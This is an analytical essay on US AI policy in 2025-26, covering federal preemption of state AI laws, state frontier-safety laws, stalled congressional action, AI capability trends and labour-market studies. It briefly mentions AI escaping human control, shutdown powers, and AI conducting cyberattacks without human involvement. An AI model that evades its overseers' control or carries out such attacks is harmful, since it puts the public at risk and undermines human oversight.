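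Their remark exposes a weakness in Johnson's position, because a Congress that knows too little to write rules can't promise that nobody will need any for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia and usually an ally of Trump, made the same objection in The Daily Signal's *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, saying, "We don't know what AI is going to be." She also doubted that states would stifle the industry, because governors want the jobs. Johnson refused to take the moratorium out.

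Senate Majority Leader John Thune told Stef Kight of Axios that the way to lead in AI was "not to come in with a heavy hand of government" but with "a light touch". Kight asked how Congress could know which policies would work in 2035. "I don't think you can," Thune replied. He thought Congress could set some basic parameters and adjust them later. That is a reasonable way to govern a fast-changing technology, but it is hard to reconcile with a ten-year freeze.

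Axios published the interview on June 25, in the same newsletter as VandeHei and Allen's "AI Marshall Plan", which required no regulation either. At that point, they and Thune disagreed much more about how urgently the country should prepare than about what the law should require of developers.

Thune expected some form of the moratorium to survive. Its supporters had softened it, and the final drafts threatened only the broadband grants of states that chose to take a share of $500 million in new money (Bullock, 2025, *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*). In July the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the provision.

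Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, looking for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Thune now said the wording should leave states "some role" in how companies operated within their borders, according to Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws*. Trump, the White House and the technology industry pressed hard for preemption, but Congress left it out of the bill.

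### The Republicans who objected

The proposals divided Trump's party. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed preemption, as did Mike Davis, a conservative activist close to Steve Bannon. They called it a bailout for Big Tech. DeSantis also complained that Congress wanted to block state rules without a "coherent regulatory scheme" to replace them, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. He was preparing an AI Bill of Rights for Florida, with parental controls and protections against harm from data centers.

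Bannon objected more to the technology itself and its effect on jobs. According to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act*, Amodei's forecast to VandeHei and Allen spread through pro-Trump media on the day they published it in their "Behind the Curtain" column. Bannon told his podcast audience that "we have to get ahead of this" or face mass unemployment among people under 30. The activist Charlie Kirk predicted that job losses would be a top issue in the 2028 election, though he also argued that college-educated Democrats would suffer first. The column thus gave Trump's critics on the right an argument against his policy. Vice President Vance had tried to reassure these voters in February 2025, promising that AI would make workers more productive and raise their wages.

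Public opinion was on the objectors' side. In a Gallup survey that CSIS cited, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while only 9% wanted it to put speed first. The results don't show whether people would prefer rules from the states or the federal government, but they help explain why so few senators would defend having no rules from either.

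### What the December 2025 order does

Congress was unwilling to act, so Trump turned to an executive order. A draft leaked on November 19, 2025, and he signed the final version on December 11. Bannon and his allies had pitched two alternative drafts to the White House that week without success. Bannon told Axios that Sacks, having "face-planted twice" in Congress, was now misleading the president.

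The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It required the commerce secretary to identify state laws that conflict with the administration's policy, including any that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs". States with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband program. The White House would also draft a bill for Congress that set a national standard and preempted conflicting state laws. In a concession to critics, the administration promised that the bill would not preempt state laws on several subjects, including child safety and data centers.

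None of this cancels a state law, because an executive order only instructs federal officials. A federal agency can preempt state law if Congress has given it the authority. Otherwise the administration must persuade a court that a particular law is invalid. Working from the November draft, Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, examined the administration's arguments and thought most were weak.

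One argument rests on the Constitution's commerce clause, which courts read as limiting how far states can burden trade with other states. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that a state law is generally allowed under the clause unless it deliberately favours local businesses over outsiders. The AI laws in dispute do not do this. Supporters of preemption prefer a 1970 case in which the court struck down an Arizona rule on packing cantaloupes and held that a law's burden on trade must not be "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefit. But the Arizona rule served only to promote the state's growers, and the court noted that it was not dealing with a safety law. To strike down New York's AI law under the 1970 test, a judge would have to decide that its safety benefits were too small to justify the burden on trade, and courts usually leave that judgment to legislators.

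Bullock thought the draft's other legal routes were no better. It told the FCC to consider a national reporting standard for AI models, but legal commentators almost all agree that the FCC has no power to regulate AI. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to declare that its ban on deceptive practices overrides certain state laws, on the theory that a state law against discriminatory results may force a model to give untrue answers. Such a policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself.

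Bullock took the threat to funding more seriously. He estimated that more than $21 billion of the $42.45 billion broadband programme was at risk. States had planned to spend that money on things other than building networks. A federal court had recently stopped the Department of Transportation from attaching immigration conditions to its grants, partly because Congress had never authorised them. States could bring a similar case over broadband, but even a state that won might wait years for its money.

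### Which states backed down

The order seems to have discouraged some states. In Utah, a committee unanimously approved a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, that would have imposed safety and transparency duties on developers, but it failed after federal officials and companies opposed it. In *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, Ko and Stroud (2026) also describe an Arizona proposal on labelling deceptive AI-made media, which lost momentum after the order. They took part in early discussions of the proposal, so they know the case well but are not neutral about it.

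Colorado is harder to interpret. Its 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination was the order's best-known target. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the suit. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. But Polis, a Democrat, had long disliked the original law and had supported federal preemption to get rid of it, so he might well have replaced it anyway. The FTC still targeted the old law when it proposed its policy statement that July, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

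The three states with laws on frontier models did not back down. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed her state's law eight days after Trump's order. Bullock had anticipated something like this, citing two conservative writers who noted that small, rural states need the broadband money, while California and New York can afford to do without it. The order therefore puts the most pressure on Republican states such as Utah and the least on the states whose laws matter most to the frontier labs.

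In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, Levy (2026) found that legislators in other states were dropping broad bills on bias in favour of specific rules on chatbots for children, AI in employment and catastrophe prevention.

No court had endorsed the administration's preemption theories by late November 2026, and the most closely related rulings were decided on other grounds. xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and the Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The suit relied on free speech, not preemption (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*), and xAI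 has appealed. The company also failed to get an injunction against a California law on disclosing training data, and that case was before a federal appeals court in July (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes furthest because it requires large developers to have an independent auditor check their safety practices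 every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws are modest compared with what VandeHei now wants. CSIS noted that California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and the newer bills in California, New York and Illinois all omit that requirement. VandeHei would revive the shutdown provision by giving his proposed federal body the power to shut down models.

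Even some conservatives accept the states' approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This reasoning is close to Johnson's worry about regulating what Congress does not understand, but it leads to a different policy. Because a disclosure law is meant to help legislators find out what the next model will do, it can work even when they don't already know.

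### The search for a federal law in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its outline for a federal law, which sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" and preemption of state rules. In the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), Johnson and other House Republican leaders promised to act on it. By then Johnson was telling technology executives, in remarks carried by Fox News, that Congress had to deliver "a single national framework". In 2024 he had wanted Congress to stay out of the way, but he now needed it to pass a law because only Congress could override state AI rules.

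Republicans agreed more on the goal than on what the legislation should contain. Axios reported that they were split over copyright, data centers and children's safety, and that Senator Josh Hawley wanted to ban AI chatbots for minors while others preferred parental controls. In June, Gold and Curi reported that the White House was offering to back measures to protect children and combat deepfakes if Congress overrode state AI laws.

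Anthropic's Mythos model also tested the administration's commitment to a light touch. After the company restricted the model's release in April, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an order to make sure powerful models were "proven safe" before release. The order Trump issued in June did not require testing and only invited companies to give the government early access. But that month his administration also used export controls to bar foreigners from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards.

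Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the House's AI task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were working on a compromise. Their June draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and, in return, barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal rules to replace the state ones.

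Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the three main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI. On November 19 Trahan called for a further change, "floor preemption", which would leave in force any state law that protected people more than the federal one.

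A federal floor would satisfy DeSantis's demand for a real federal scheme but not Trump's complaint, since states could still go beyond the national standard in fifty different ways. Trahan's party is now in a stronger position to insist on a floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). They would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and the law could leave in place the state rules he has spent two years trying to remove.

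## Does the evidence show that Washington is unprepared?

By December 2026, enough time had passed to check VandeHei and Allen's main claims. The best test of Washington's preparedness began on September 8, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and members of both parties called for action.

### What Washington did after Coxon's resignation

Coxon's warning spread further once a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, supported it. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he also said that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. Within days, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were calling for slower AI development.

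The House was about to leave Washington until early November. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that a group of Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Johnson said he would put regulation to a vote "if we had the solution". Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) reported that he preferred to start with a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs.

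The Senate already had a bill to work from, which Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced in earlier years. It would make companies report serious risks in frontier models and plan how to deal with them. Kight (2026) reported in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* that Thune thought "the threats are real" but also complained of fear mongering. He described two disagreements with Democrats. His bill let companies choose whether to have a model tested before release, while Democrats wanted to make testing compulsory. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted to let the Commerce Department write AI rules, which Thune feared would make the executive branch too strong.

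Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a more ambitious draft from Senate negotiators. The draft would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The blocking power was close to what VandeHei was asking for that month.

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was also negotiating with Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks had stopped and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated". Although he was newly alarmed about AI, the question of how much power the government should have over it remained unsettled. According to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly have passed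 before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

Trump called recent fears about AI safety a "hoax". Thune, who had spoken to him privately, believed he was "not really dug in" against guardrails and would prefer to let companies work out how to secure their own systems. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks among its other members. The group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should be responsible for.

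The force looks a little like the working group with "actual authority" that VandeHei proposed in July, but according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), Trump did not say what powers it would have. The force has at least begun some practical work, since Anthropic says it is helping develop a process for reporting safety incidents.

Democrats won both chambers in November, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Hickenlooper, 2026). He asked them to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement. Senator Ruben Gallego had already proposed a select committee with the power to subpoena testimony and documents. According to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*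 (Giella, 2026), Van Hollen answered with a plan to create a joint committee of both chambers, require independent evaluation of leading AI companies, and make those companies legally liable for the risks their products create.

Senator Elissa Slotkin wants to model a joint committee on the one that oversaw atomic energy, the precedent VandeHei and Allen had used in June 2025. Three House members from both parties are starting a caucus on AI safety. But Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that the main AI bills were still in committee in December. Three months after Coxon resigned, Congress had produced several plans for studying and regulating AI but passed no broad safety law.

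### Ignorance, or disagreement about what to do?

Some of this evidence supports VandeHei and Allen's view that Washington does not grasp what is happening. Johnson warned against rushing into rules that Congress does not yet understand. In May 2026, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, and a co-author who had advised a different president argued in The New York Times that Washington lacked urgency. Their experience inside different administrations makes them useful witnesses. But officials can lack urgency because they doubt the danger or have other priorities, so the complaint does not establish that they are ignorant.

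Merve Hickok, an AI policy specialist, told a House committee in March 2023 that the country lacked the laws, the public education and the "expertise in government" to manage AI. But Hickok and Marc Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023 by holding much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. Schumer's forums also count against VandeHei and Allen's early remedy, because senators had a whole autumn of expert briefings and no broad law followed.

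Another explanation is that politicians understand the issue well enough but want different things. Basu, an Axios reporter, described a president who wants to build faster and regulate less, and progressives such as Bernie Sanders who would ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. He thought this made consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable" in 2026, and probably until early 2029, whoever controlled Congress. Outside Axios, Touchberry (2026) also found lawmakers "all over the map", even within their own parties, in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*. The Associated Press blamed "political intransigence" in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), carried by PBS News.

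This explanation fits the Senate talks better than ignorance does. Thune has worked on AI policy for years, accepts that the threats are real and had a bill ready. He and the Democrats could not agree on whether testing should be compulsory or who should write the rules, and a briefing on the latest model would not have resolved either question. Trump is harder to explain this way because he denies the danger itself. Better information might change his mind, but the heads of the labs had already been warning about the risks in public.

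Congress also has a poor record on more familiar technology. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* pointed out that it had stalled on privacy and social media. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, attributed this to technology executives writing their own rules and funding politicians. He doubted that Congress would "ever bite the hand that feeds it".

VandeHei and Allen are therefore right that Washington is unprepared, in the sense that it has no agreed rules and no body with clear authority over frontier models. Their claim that ignorance is the cause has weaker support. Voters may do more than briefings to make Washington better prepared. In exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

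### Has AI moved as fast as the columns said?

VandeHei and Allen have been largely right about how fast AI is advancing. Two months before their column on white-collar jobs, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a way to measure AI progress by how long tasks take people. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated the length of task each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching just under an hour for the best model. If that trend continued, by late 2026 models would handle tasks that take people most of a working day.

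The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best models' scores on it have also kept rising.

These results undermine the idea that Congress could wait because AI was about to stall. They also weaken VandeHei and Allen's remark in June 2025 that nobody understood how powerful AI would be in a year, because progress on METR's measure had been regular enough for a government to plan around, at least roughly. But nobody could predict from the trend when particular abilities would arrive, such as the skill at finding security flaws that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

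Neither measure shows how quickly AI changes the world outside the tests. A model may be able to do a day's work on a well-defined programming task long before a company trusts it with a job. The columns were less accurate about the pace of change outside the tests than about progress on them.

### Jobs after eighteen months

In May 2025, when Amodei forecast unemployment of 10-20%, the American rate was 4.2%, and at the end of that year it was 4.4%. In July 2026 VandeHei conceded that there was "little evidence of substantial job loss" due wholly to AI. The earliest date in the forecast had passed by then, but the latest is May 2030, so it is too early to say that Amodei was wrong.

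The forecast about entry-level jobs has more support. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared age groups within the same firms. In the first version of the study, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

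Because the Stanford economists compared workers inside the same firm, a general slump at that firm cannot explain the gap. The decline was also concentrated where people used AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Both may have hurt young programmers more than their older colleagues. The economists found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms, which makes these explanations less likely but does not rule them out.

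In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard studied résumés and job postings covering 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to build AI into its work. Junior employment fell at these firms compared with others, while senior employment kept growing. Most of the fall came from slower hiring rather than layoffs, as VandeHei and Allen had expected. However, firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect whom they hire.

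Two other studies found little or no effect on the labour market. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on either, and their estimates ruled out average changes larger than 1%. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab studied the whole American labour market. They found that in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet spread, and that some of the change had begun before ChatGPT.

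The four studies can be reconciled. If firms hired fewer beginners in a few occupations, young applicants would suffer while average pay, hours and national unemployment barely moved. That harm is a reason to give students the warning VandeHei and Allen wanted, but it is far smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and it has not come "almost overnight". The studies' data end in 2025 or earlier, before companies had today's agents, so they are better evidence of what AI had done by then than of what it will do in the rest of Amodei's five years.

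### Executives who warn about their own products

VandeHei and Allen rely heavily on people who sell AI and on unnamed officials. By October 2026, many people in Washington had lost patience with the sellers. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described lawmakers and staff in both parties who wished AI founders would stop talking about catastrophe and just build their products safely. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Amodei complaining about his "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said that nobody could trust billionaires to make decisions that keep the public safe. Moreno's complaint is a reason to discount the warnings, but Khanna's is closer to an argument for the regulator VandeHei wants. Several of Curi's sources were also anonymous, so they deserve the same caution as VandeHei and Allen's.

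Some critics also called Hubinger's post about extinction "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. A company may well benefit if people think its product is uniquely powerful, but it is less obvious why it would want investors to hear that it has no plan for controlling that product.

A better reason for doubt is that executives risk little by issuing warnings. As Axios noted, they can propose sweeping policies that Congress will never adopt and "still claim they warned Washington". Companies' record on actual legislation is more informative, and it is mixed. Anthropic had broadly opposed overriding state AI laws, but it circulated a bill that would have done so, then retreated from parts of it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, called OpenAI's proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop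 states from regulating.

Officials also complained that Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told the government on October 8 and the public a day later. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Axios. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. If the official is right, Anthropic was quicker to talk about future dangers than about incidents that had already happened. That would be a good reason to require incident reports by law, though weak grounds for assuming that the dangers are invented.

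VandeHei and Allen answer such suspicions with the question they took from Amodei, "What if they're right?" It is a fair reply to anyone who rejects a warning only because the speaker profits from AI, since people can have selfish motives and still be correct. It also supports modest precautions, such as testing and incident reports, that are worth having even if disaster is unlikely.

But the question does not make disaster any more likely, and it does not show whether Congress should choose Thune's reporting rules or Sanders's ban. Vice President JD Vance could likewise ask what happens if he is right to fear that China will overtake an America that pauses. Knowing how bad the worst outcome could be is not enough to choose between slowing down and racing. A government also needs evidence about which danger is greater and which policy would reduce it.

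### The November outages

VandeHei and Allen's own example in "When reality shouts" most clearly shows the weakness of "Just believe them" as a rule. They took glitches at airports and banks as a sign that AI was slipping out of its makers' control.

The failures were real and serious. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, listed problems that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The reporters wrote that these appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The administration dismisses fears about AI, so it has an interest in saying this, but VandeHei and Allen had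 already published much of the same explanation.

In *Trust, but prepare*, published six days before "When reality shouts", VandeHei and Allen (2026) told readers to understand the different causes and not to panic. The government had attributed the nationwide grounding of flights on November 13 to a botched replacement of old copper wires with fibre. According to that account, which did not involve AI, a network problem then overwhelmed older equipment.

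The banks are a better example, although the connection is indirect and the AI involved does what its users ask. An AI model finds a flaw in old software, engineers rush out a repair before hackers can exploit the flaw, and the repair breaks something else. VandeHei and Allen cited a report that banking executives and NSA officials had told lawmakers that such repairs contributed to some of the outages. Political Wire's *How AI Is Driving Mass Tech Outages* (2026) quoted a Politico report that AI was making such flaws easier to find and that security experts expected mass outages to become standard.

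"Trust, but prepare" contained stronger evidence of danger, which VandeHei and Allen left out of the later column. Google had just identified, for the first time, attackers whose AI found weaknesses and launched cyberattacks with no human involved. Even this is a case of people misusing AI, and a government would respond to it differently than to a model that had escaped its developers.

The outages do support VandeHei and Allen's narrower claim that most companies and much of the government are "woefully unprepared" for AI-powered cyberattacks. If replacing some old wires can ground flights nationwide, the air traffic network is poorly equipped to withstand a deliberate attack.
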